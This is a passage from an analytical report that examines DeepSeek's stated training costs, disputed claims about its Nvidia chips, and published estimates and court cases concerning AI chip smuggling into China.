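Other comparisons give similar results. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used separate formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU hours for a model like V3. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, about 11 times as many as V3. The design of the models can account for most of that difference, because Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, also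 about 11 times as many as V3 uses, and the two companies trained on similar amounts of text.

Anyone can check the size of an open-weight model, but only DeepSeek knows exactly how many tokens it used. Amodei noted that outsiders therefore cannot be completely sure of the $6 million figure, though he accepted it.

DeepSeek wrote that the total left out earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which engineers remove or change one part of a system to see how much it matters. The table also has no line for salaries, data collection, or training the R1-series model whose reasoning examples DeepSeek used to improve V3. Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, said in January 2025 that a $6 million training run is possible only if a laboratory has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research.

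In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, estimated DeepSeek's wider costs. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history, and put the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. DeepSeek shared these machines with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two used them for trading, research and answering users' questions as well as for training. It would therefore be misleading to treat $1.6 billion as the cost of V3, or $5.576 million as the cost of building DeepSeek.

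### The separate cost of R1

Many journalists reported the $6 million as R1's cost, although DeepSeek had published it for V3. As of January 2025, the company had given no cost for R1. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left it out deliberately, because the true figure would show that it had more chips than it wanted to admit.

That September, *Nature* published a revised version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which gave a figure of 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 rate. Of these, 101,000 hours went to R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason purely by trial and error, 41,000 to R1 itself, and 5,000 to producing training examples. The main runs used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 on R1. The total excludes DeepSeek's trial runs with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

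This was far cheaper than Patel and colleagues had suggested, and closer to Amodei's view that making R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". The evidence still comes from DeepSeek, and the hours again cover only the successful runs. With V3's hours added, the total is 2,935,000 hours, or $5.87 million. The January 2025 claim that R1 had cost "under $6 million" therefore happens to be about right for the final training runs of both models together. Fifteen months later, Quartz (2026) still attributed that cost to R1.

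The comparison with American spending was more misleading than the figure itself, because it set the cost of one Chinese training run against the billions that American companies had raised to fund all their operations. Amodei said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He estimated that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier. Together, those estimates would make a model like V3 about eight times cheaper to train in the normal course of progress. Eight times $5.576 million is about $45 million, which fits what he disclosed about Claude. Amodei had an interest in making DeepSeek look ordinary and gave no exact cost, but he did compare one training run with another.

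The $5.576 million figure has held up as an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for V3's final training. The story of the "$6 million model" wrongly implied that a newcomer could produce such a model for that sum, which DeepSeek never claimed.

### How "Hopper" became "H100"

The 50,000 figure predates R1. In November 2024 Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, posted on X that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips. Hopper chips include the H800 and H20 as well as the H100.

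Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, brought the number to a much larger audience on 23 January 2025, in a CNBC interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He described an "AI war" between the United States and China (Newsio, 2025). According to a transcript by GoTranscript, he said that Chinese laboratories had more H100s than people thought, and added, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s". He said the company could not talk about them because having them broke American export controls.

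Wang cited no source or document. Scale AI sold training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta, which stood to gain if Americans attributed DeepSeek's success to smuggling rather than better engineering. But Wang also said that Scale AI's own tests had placed R1 at or near the top.

Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview on 27 January. Musk runs xAI, another American competitor, and his reply gave no evidence. Amodei also spoke of "50,000 H100's" in some interviews. The Express Tribune then wrote that Wang had "confirmed" the use of banned H100s, and dropped the words "My understanding is" from his quote. Within a few days, three heads of AI companies and several newspapers appeared to agree on a number that none of them had established independently.

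Amodei corrected himself in a footnote to his essay. He had assumed that "Hopper" meant the H100, the best-known Hopper chip, but the reporting described a mixture of Hopper chips. heise online suggested that Wang had made the same mistake. Patel and colleagues rejected the H100 claim on 31 January, writing that 50,000 Hopper chips were "not the same as 50,000 H100".

### Converting the chips to H100-equivalents

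Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. According to heise online, their full estimate also included 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s from the generation before Hopper. In H100-equivalents, an H800 counts the same as an H100, and an H20 counts for much less.

| Chip | Reported number | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
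| H800 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 0.15 | 4,500 |
| All Hopper chips | 50,000 | | 24,500 |

The H20's factor of 0.1496 is its speed in Nvidia's specifications, 296 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Richard Windsor's estimate of 14% would lower the total slightly, to 24,200, and a generous factor of 0.2 would raise it to 26,000. DeepSeek's 10,000 A100s, at about 0.3 each, would add another 3,000 H100e. On any of these assumptions, the company had roughly half the computing power of 50,000 H100s.

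Amodei's correction changes one of his own comparisons, though he wrote that it "doesn't change the situation much". He had put DeepSeek's chip stock at a third to a half of xAI's largest cluster, which contained 100,000 H100s. Measured by processing speed, the stock was about a quarter of that cluster.

Wang's number is more plausible as a measure of how many users DeepSeek could serve. When a model writes an answer, its chips often spend more time fetching data from memory than calculating. An H20 can read about 4 terabytes a second from memory, and an H100 about 3.35. Measured by memory speed alone, the reported mix would equal about 56,000 H100s. DeepSeek could therefore make good use of the H20s after training a model, but this is not evidence that it had obtained them illegally.

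DeepSeek's parent had bought its A100s in 2021, before these controls existed, and Nvidia could legally sell both the H800 and the H20 to China for a time. Only the 10,000 H100s had to be smuggled, since the United States had barred their sale to China from the start. Smuggling them would still be a serious violation, but it involves a fifth as many chips as Wang claimed.

SemiAnalysis did not explain in the public part of its article how it counted the chips. Its numbers are all round, and it introduced them with "we believe". It may have had good sources in the industry, but outsiders cannot check them. The estimate is strong evidence against Wang's version only because his figure appears to be a garbled form of it. Even if SemiAnalysis was wrong, nobody has published a better reason to believe that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Wang's claim has failed on both the type of chip and the computing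 power it implied.

DeepSeek could still have owned far more chips than the 2,048 it used to train V3. Companies need extra chips for experiments and for serving customers. DeepSeek said only how many chips it used for particular runs, so owning many more would not prove that it had lied about the cost.

### The House Select Committee's April 2025 report

On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report on DeepSeek's data collection, censorship, alleged copying of American models, and chips. The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, issued it together. They wrote that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips and reportedly used "tens of thousands" that were restricted from export to China at the time of the report.

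The committee investigated some matters itself, obtaining Chinese corporate records and a letter from OpenAI, for example. But its footnotes for the number of chips lead back to the SemiAnalysis article. The committee's figure of 60,000 adds 10,000 A100s to the same estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips, so it does not confirm the earlier figure.

The word "currently" also matters because American rules restricted every type of chip on the list by the time the report appeared. The government had imposed a licence requirement on the H20 only a week earlier. A company that had bought a chip legally did not break the law when Washington later restricted further sales of it. The House Select Committee on the CCP's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), blurred this distinction by putting the number under the heading "Illicit Chip Procurement".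 It also said that DeepSeek had reportedly developed its model "using over 60,000 Nvidia chips", whereas the report described how many chips the company had.

The committee's best evidence of smuggling came from Singapore, where police had raided 22 locations and prosecutors had charged three men. The committee described this as a case about illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. But the Reuters headlines in its footnotes describe a fraud case that the media had linked to Nvidia chips, and a minister saying that the servers "may" contain them. The case was a good reason to investigate, but it did not establish that DeepSeek had received any chips.

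The committee also showed that Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue had risen as China's fell, although deliveries to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. It suggested that some of the chips not delivered there might be going to China. Nvidia answered that its Singapore revenue reflected billing addresses, often for subsidiaries of American customers, and that it shipped those products elsewhere. The revenue figures cannot settle the dispute, because a billing address does not show where a chip ends up.

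In a separate letter, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked Nvidia for details of customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, according to Claims Journal (2025). The committee wanted more money for enforcement, continued limits on the H20, rewards for whistleblowers, and chips that can verify their own location. It also asked for controls on remote access to American chips. The Commerce Department included a limited version of these controls in its January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which bars remote use by the Chinese military and other prohibited users. It included a broader version in a separate rule that November.

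The parts the committee quoted from documents Nvidia later produced did not show a hidden stock of H100s. House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), a letter from Moolenaar to the commerce secretary, focused on the technical help Nvidia had given DeepSeek with H800s. Moolenaar quoted an internal Nvidia record that V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours". That wording matches a sentence in DeepSeek's own technical report, and a quoted phrase about the "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" also matches the report. Nvidia's staff may have copied both from DeepSeek, in which case the record does not independently confirm the figure.

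Moolenaar was now using the case to demand strict enforcement of the new rule on H200 sales. He argued that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary civilian customer before reports emerged that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek's models. That concern applies whether or not DeepSeek had smuggled any chips.

### The claims about H100s and Blackwells after R1

Nvidia denied in January 2025 that R1 showed a breach of US export rules, as Saleem reported in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is "Fully" Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. That June, an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get more. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Neither the official nor Nvidia published the underlying evidence.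 Nvidia knows more than most about where its chips go, but it also had an obvious reason to deny that they had reached a buyer illegally.

In December 2025 The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Blackwells, newer chips that Nvidia had never been allowed to sell to China. According to Bloomberg's summary of the report, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), buyers allegedly installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for the server makers to inspect the sites, then took the equipment apart and shipped it to China. The Decoder added that the smugglers reportedly preferred small servers with eight chips each because these were easier to transport.

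Nvidia called the scheme "farfetched" and said it had seen no evidence of such temporary data centres but would follow up any report. The method is physically possible, and the account is detailed enough to investigate. But The Information published no serial numbers, shipping documents or photographs that would let an outsider link the chips to DeepSeek.

On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to the version of the story in Arab News, the official believed the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

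The official's claim is more specific than the earlier ones because it names a region and a generation of chip. A government can also have intelligence it cannot publish. But the official may have relied on the same people as The Information, in which case the two reports are not independent. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from the model before releasing it. If that is true, outsiders can learn very little from the absence of such signs.

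Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, said that DeepSeek's alleged reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed how badly China lacked its own AI chips, and that H200 sales would give its companies a "lifeline". Jensen Huang and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had argued that selling American chips would discourage Huawei from trying harder to catch up. A company's use of smuggled chips is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether legal sales would help Chinese AI companies more than they would slow Huawei.

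### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released a preview of the model, V4, on 24 April 2026. Its technical report covered both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had verified one important method, expert parallelism, on both. This method spreads the specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model across many chips. EHangzhou is the Hangzhou government's English-language site and has an interest in promoting a local company, but its description is fairly careful.

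Fortune (2026) went further and wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train V4. Verifying expert parallelism on Ascend chips does not show that DeepSeek trained the whole model on them, because it would need expert parallelism just to answer users' questions with those chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* judged, after the technical report came out, that the model "probably still relied on Nvidia GPUs". This was a guess because DeepSeek did not give a full account of its training hardware for V4, although it had for V3.

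Other evidence suggests that Huawei's chips played a larger part in running V4 than in training it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia's after repeated failures. When V4 came out, DeepSeek warned that it might be able to serve only a limited number of requests until Huawei shipped more of its new Ascend 950PR systems, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*. *SLAI T-Rex*, a July 2026 paper, describes post-training V4 models on Ascend hardware. But post-training can be a tiny part of the work. It took 5,000 of the 2,788,000 GPU hours used to train V3.

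If DeepSeek did train V4 on Nvidia chips, it could have used its old H800s, its H20s, or chips it rented legally in another country, rather than Blackwells or smuggled chips. But its silence is less reassuring than its openness in 2024, when it described the chips it had used and could point to a period in which Nvidia had sold them legally.

Whether DeepSeek used banned chips is undecided, and no one has published evidence that places one in a DeepSeek data centre. The published evidence suggests that DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1, which were legal when Nvidia sold them, and the arithmetic is consistent with this. DeepSeek may also have owned smuggled H100s, but the evidence for that is an estimate by SemiAnalysis and a claim by one unnamed official. The allegation that it used Blackwell chips for V4 is more plausible, because two news organisations reported it from inside sources and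 DeepSeek has not given a full account.

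## The count of smuggled chips

Whether or not DeepSeek used banned chips, other buyers in China obtained some. Between October 2023 and April 2026, researchers' estimates of smuggling rose from hundreds of chips a year to hundreds of thousands. Smuggling did grow, but researchers also measured it differently, counting either chips or H100-equivalents over either one year or two. Later researchers reused parts of earlier estimates, so agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

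### The first estimates, in October 2023

Grunewald and Aird (2023) made one of the first public estimates in *AI chip smuggling into China*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They expected smugglers to bring hundreds of restricted chips into China during 2023, with a 95% interval of 25 to 5,000. A leading AI laboratory then had tens of thousands of chips, so a few hundred could not have supported a competitor.

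They also asked how many chips smugglers could move in 2025 if they tried to operate on a large scale and Washington took no new measures against them. Their central estimate was 5,500, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000, and they put the chance of more than 25,000 at about 20%. They considered two schemes. In the first, shell companies in several countries would place small orders with Nvidia's distributors and send the chips on, which would yield about 1,500 a year. In the second, smugglers would set up real cloud companies, which rent out computing power, as fronts for buying in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, which would yield about 14,000.

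Three weeks later, CNAS published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald. They thought independent entrepreneurs, not the Chinese state, ran most of the existing trade. They expected smuggling to grow because Chinese developers would want more computing power, the best chips would move further ahead of what China could legally buy, and a larger world supply of chips would create more chances to divert them. They thought a determined effort could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. They used this forecast to argue for a register of exported chips, random inspections and about $57 million more a year for the Bureau of Industry and Security.

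CSIS gave a higher number in its analysis of the October 2023 rules. It wrote that smaller Chinese businesses had smuggled restricted chips and that about 40,000 to 50,000 "of these chips" were already in China. But the figure may include A100s that Nvidia sold there legally until October 2022.

### The estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024

In 2024 journalists found a much larger market. *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors advertising banned Nvidia chips and reached 25 of them. *The New York Times* found a similar number, and one seller described an order of 2,000 chips. *The Information* traced an order for about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, from a company in eastern China. A broker in Malaysia helped the buyer set up a shell company there, with its own website and email address, and rented space in a data centre to fool any inspectors from Nvidia. The chips went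 to China some weeks later.

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, used these reports to estimate that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. At those averages, the listings would total about 98,000 chips, but they warned that the data were patchy and that some listings were probably fake.

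They got most of their estimate by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. They assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The reports they collected suggested an average of only about 200 chips a year per seller, and at that rate 70 sellers would sell just 14,000 a year. They assumed much higher volumes because journalists had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. If both ranges follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips a year per seller, which multiply to about 118,000 chips a year. The estimate therefore depends on how common large orders were, and reporters are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones.

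The model also covered cloud companies acting as fronts, but the authors gave only a 20% chance that smugglers used this method alongside the smaller sellers in 2024.

They wrote in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, and in another that such a total was more likely than not. Their model's 90% interval runs from about 17,000 to 772,000, which implies roughly a 60% chance that the true number was above 100,000. "Strongly suggests" is therefore firmer than their numbers support.

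The authors proposed having exporters report where their chips went, rewarding whistleblowers, and increasing the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget from $191 million to $313 million. The bureau had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. A high estimate of smuggling strengthened the case for these measures, but the authors published their code and assumptions, so readers can check the estimate. They also concluded that the controls still significantly constrained Chinese companies, so their paper offers little support for the claim that smuggling has made the controls useless.

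### Why the totals rose again

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure into 2025 and reached a two-year total of 452,000 H100e. In April 2026 Epoch AI published a median of about 660,000 H100e for the same two years, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's median is almost five times the CNAS figure of 140,000, but the two use different units and cover different periods.

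| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100e (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

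For 2024, Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips is about 25% higher than the CNAS figure. Its total in H100 equivalents is more than 50% higher because it assumed that more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips then rose by about two thirds in 2025, while their computing power tripled because about half of that year's chips were Blackwells.

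The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its number of sellers for that year and most of its assumptions about sales volumes from CNAS. All three also rely on many of the same newspaper investigations. If those investigations were misleading, all three totals would be wrong in the same direction.

### How Epoch AI made its estimate

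Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips twice, once from chips leaving the legal supply chain and once from sales inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

For the diversion estimate, the researchers listed 12 cases from indictments and press reports, ranging from a college student with six chips to schemes worth billions of dollars. Together the cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Servers made by Supermicro account for about 141,000 H100e and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed for about 111,000, together nearly nine tenths of the total. The other ten cases add about 30,000.

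The researchers then lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, assuming that reports were about 80% accurate overall. They also allowed for the chance that some chips in the two largest cases never reached China, using a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for Supermicro's servers and zero to 50,000 for Megaspeed's missing chips. Finally, they raised the total to account for undiscovered smuggling.

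They combined these guesses in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from its assumed range, calculates a total, and repeats this thousands of times. The results give the median and the 90% interval. The method shows how uncertain the answer is only if the assumed ranges are right, which the simulation does not test.

For example, suppose three quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, along with all the chips in the smaller cases. That makes about 191,000 H100e, or 153,000 after a 20% reduction for inaccurate reports. The total then depends on the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggling that these cases represent.

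| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 H100e |
| 25% | 612,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 191,000 H100e |

Epoch AI used a median detection rate of about 25%. Its main text gives the 90% interval as 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%. The difference mainly affects the low end of the smuggling estimate. The researchers based the rate partly on their detection figures for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). These are reasonable comparisons, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

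A single detection rate may also be wrong for cases of such different sizes. Investigators are more likely to notice a company that buys $2.5 billion of servers than a trader who sells a few dozen chips a month. If they had found every large scheme but only a tenth of the smaller ones, the calculation above would give about 370,000 H100e. A 25% rate for all cases implies that undiscovered smugglers moved about three times as much as all the discovered ones together, including Megaspeed and Supermicro's customer. This is possible, since Epoch AI's median is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but it would require several more huge schemes or a very large number of small ones.

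For the resale estimate, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the sales per seller, as CNAS had done. They assumed 20 to 200 sellers in 2025 and allowed for larger volumes between April and July, when the US government was blocking H20 sales. They also assumed that only about 82% of smuggled chips passed through these sellers, because some buyers arrange their own smuggling, and raised the total accordingly.

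The diversion estimate had a median of about 530,000 H100e and the resale estimate about 700,000. The researchers averaged the simulated results, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median is 660,000, while a weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000. The combined figure is higher because both sets of results include some extremely high totals, which pull the averages upwards.

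Averaging also made the interval narrower. The combined estimate implies a 5% chance that the total was below 290,000, while the low ends of the diversion and resale estimates were 180,000 and 230,000. The narrower interval would be justified if errors in the two estimates were unrelated and tended to cancel out, but both draw on some of the same reports. Epoch AI called it "almost certain" that the total was above 300,000. Its diversion estimate alone implies about a 1 in 5 chance that the total was lower, if the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

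### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men connected with Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro shipped the servers to Taiwan and delivered them to the Southeast Asian company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. To deceive Supermicro's compliance staff, the group allegedly set up thousands of non-working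 "dummy" servers in a warehouse. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies before a Commerce Department inspection.

Prosecutors gave two sums, which many people have confused. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors explicitly said that at least $510 million worth had reached China, between late April and mid-May 2025. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters opened their report by describing charges of helping to smuggle "at least $2.5 billion" of technology to China. But prosecutors wrote in the indictment that "most" of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction had gone there. If "most" means more than half by value, the amount is above $1.25 billion, which is why Epoch AI used that figure as the bottom of its range.

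Epoch AI converted $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, the $510 million worth of chips that prosecutors allege a single group sent to China in about three weeks would amount to about 16,000 chips.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw had pleaded not guilty and that Chang had not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

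The guilty plea is strong evidence that the scheme was real, but it does not establish how much of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. Prosecutors can win a conspiracy case without proving an exact number.

### The Megaspeed case

The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker because it rests on a gap between two counts. Bloomberg calculated from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. Thairath Online's summary of the investigation put this at around 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed's data-centre servers and found the equivalent of some 86,000 chips. Epoch AI's list gives the difference of 50,000.

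Diversion to China would explain the gap, but so would other things. Some chips might have been in storage or on their way to a data centre when Nvidia counted. Nvidia counted servers that Megaspeed owned, so it would have missed hardware that Megaspeed imported for somebody else. A chip that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear twice in customs records. Megaspeed also had a legal reason to buy so many chips, since it rented computing power outside China to customers including Alibaba, which American rules allowed at the time. Epoch AI sensibly included zero in its range, although its headline total of alleged chips counts all 50,000.

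On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice Departments disclosed that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. They described an inspection in Singapore in June 2025, carried out with local police, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month and that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

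Singapore's police had found no offence, but they warned Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and barred her from returning to the country. Their investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed said on 12 November that it was investigating its own export practices, and has announced an audit of its restricted chips. The audit could explain the gap if outsiders can check the serial numbers, but the company has an interest in the result.

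AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reported that the United States was looking into an alleged affair between Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, who is accused of spying for Beijing. This made the case front-page news, but the spying allegation is unproven and has no direct bearing on how many chips are missing. As of early December 2026, the United States has announced no charges against Megaspeed.

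Without Megaspeed, Epoch AI's list would fall from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100e, and more than four fifths of the remainder would come from Supermicro.

### Banned chips on sale in China

Evidence from inside China is useful because it concerns chips that have already arrived. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers had brought in more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. It based this on sales contracts, company documents and interviews with people in the trade. Sellers described the B200 as the most popular banned chip and the easiest to find. One company had reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware.

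Epoch AI converted $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Supermicro's servers were common in this market, and the $510 million of shipments in the indictment fell within the same three months. The newspaper and the prosecutors may have described many of the same servers, so adding their totals could count those servers twice. Multiplying the *Financial Times* figure by four could overstate the yearly total, because demand for smuggled chips was unusually high while Chinese companies could not buy the H20.

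Official documents give smaller but firmer numbers. Chinese tax invoices show that the server company Sharetronic sold 276 Supermicro servers and 32 Dell servers, all with banned Nvidia chips, to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The Supermicro model normally holds eight chips, so the Supermicro servers alone would contain about 2,200. The invoices don't show where Sharetronic got the servers.

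In 2024, C4ADS, a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for *The New York Times* and found 12 Chinese state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted chips (C4ADS 2024). C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain fewer than 500 chips.

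C4ADS could follow hundreds of chips through trade records, while the totals in the models are in the hundreds of thousands. The models could still be right, since smugglers relabel their goods and the largest alleged scheme used unmarked boxes, but much of the total is inferred.

### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia has repeatedly rejected reports of large-scale smuggling. In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters in Taiwan that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, and added that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. Earlier that month Nvidia had mocked Anthropic for writing that smugglers hid processors in fake pregnancy bumps and packed chips with live lobsters. Those stories came from real customs cases, but they involved ordinary computer parts, so Nvidia had some reason to object to their use as evidence about AI chips.

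Huang's broader statement has proved wrong. Journalists had published detailed evidence of diversion the year before, and Singapore had already charged three men over $390 million of servers. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that another $510 million of servers went to China in the weeks around his remarks. The weight of the largest systems was irrelevant, because the Supermicro and Dell servers on sale in China were much smaller and companies ship such servers by air every day.

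Nvidia has a better argument about how useful smuggled chips are. After the *Financial Times* report, it said that building data centres from smuggled products was a losing proposition because it serviced and supported only authorised ones. Without that support, buyers may well have had more breakdowns and idle chips, in which case a smuggled H100 would do less useful work than a legal one. But this does not show that few people bought them. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips often cost little more than legal ones did in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests a well-supplied market.

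Nvidia also had limited means of knowing where its chips ended up. It sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers, according to a Tom's Hardware article on Megaspeed, so it often does not deal with the final owner. Its inspections can catch a careless smuggler, but the Malaysian broker in the $120 million case had rented a data centre to pass them. In the Supermicro case, the dummy servers were meant to deceive people who came to inspect the real ones.

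Nvidia's public statements were also more confident than its actions. When Bloomberg published its investigation of Megaspeed, Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, but it had stopped selling to Megaspeed about six months earlier. This suggests that Nvidia knew of more serious doubts than it admitted, though it does not prove that Nvidia was lying, since a supplier can reasonably drop a customer on suspicion alone. Prosecutors have not charged Nvidia in the Supermicro case, and the published charges do not contradict a narrower claim that Nvidia did not knowingly supply smugglers.

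### Were the early estimates too low?

In 2023, Grunewald and his colleagues correctly said that smuggling was small but would grow, and that smugglers would use Southeast Asian companies to buy chips in bulk. But their central estimates of how many chips were smuggled were far too low. Grunewald and Fist recalled in 2025 that they had given a 50% chance of more than 12,500 smuggled chips in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their new median for that year was 11 times as high.

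The forecast for 2025 was less accurate. Grunewald and Aird's central estimate was 5,500 chips for the whole year, but prosecutors allege that the Supermicro group moved about three times that number in three weeks. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, which is above the top of Grunewald and Aird's 95% interval. They had stressed that their numbers were highly uncertain, but a reader who relied on their central estimate to judge the threat would have badly underestimated it.

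The CNAS estimate for 2024 may have been too low as well, because it gave little weight to bulk buying through front companies. Prosecutors say the company at the centre of the Supermicro case was already placing orders that year. But most of the shipments may have come later, as those involved allegedly became bolder.

The evidence supports the claim that smugglers have brought tens of thousands of advanced chips into China. The $510 million of servers would account for about 16,000 chips, and "most" of the $2.5 billion would account for more than 40,000. Sun's guilty plea, the Sharetronic invoices and the *Financial Times* investigation also support a trade of that size. Totals in the hundreds of thousands are plausible but unconfirmed, because they depend on smuggling that nobody has found.

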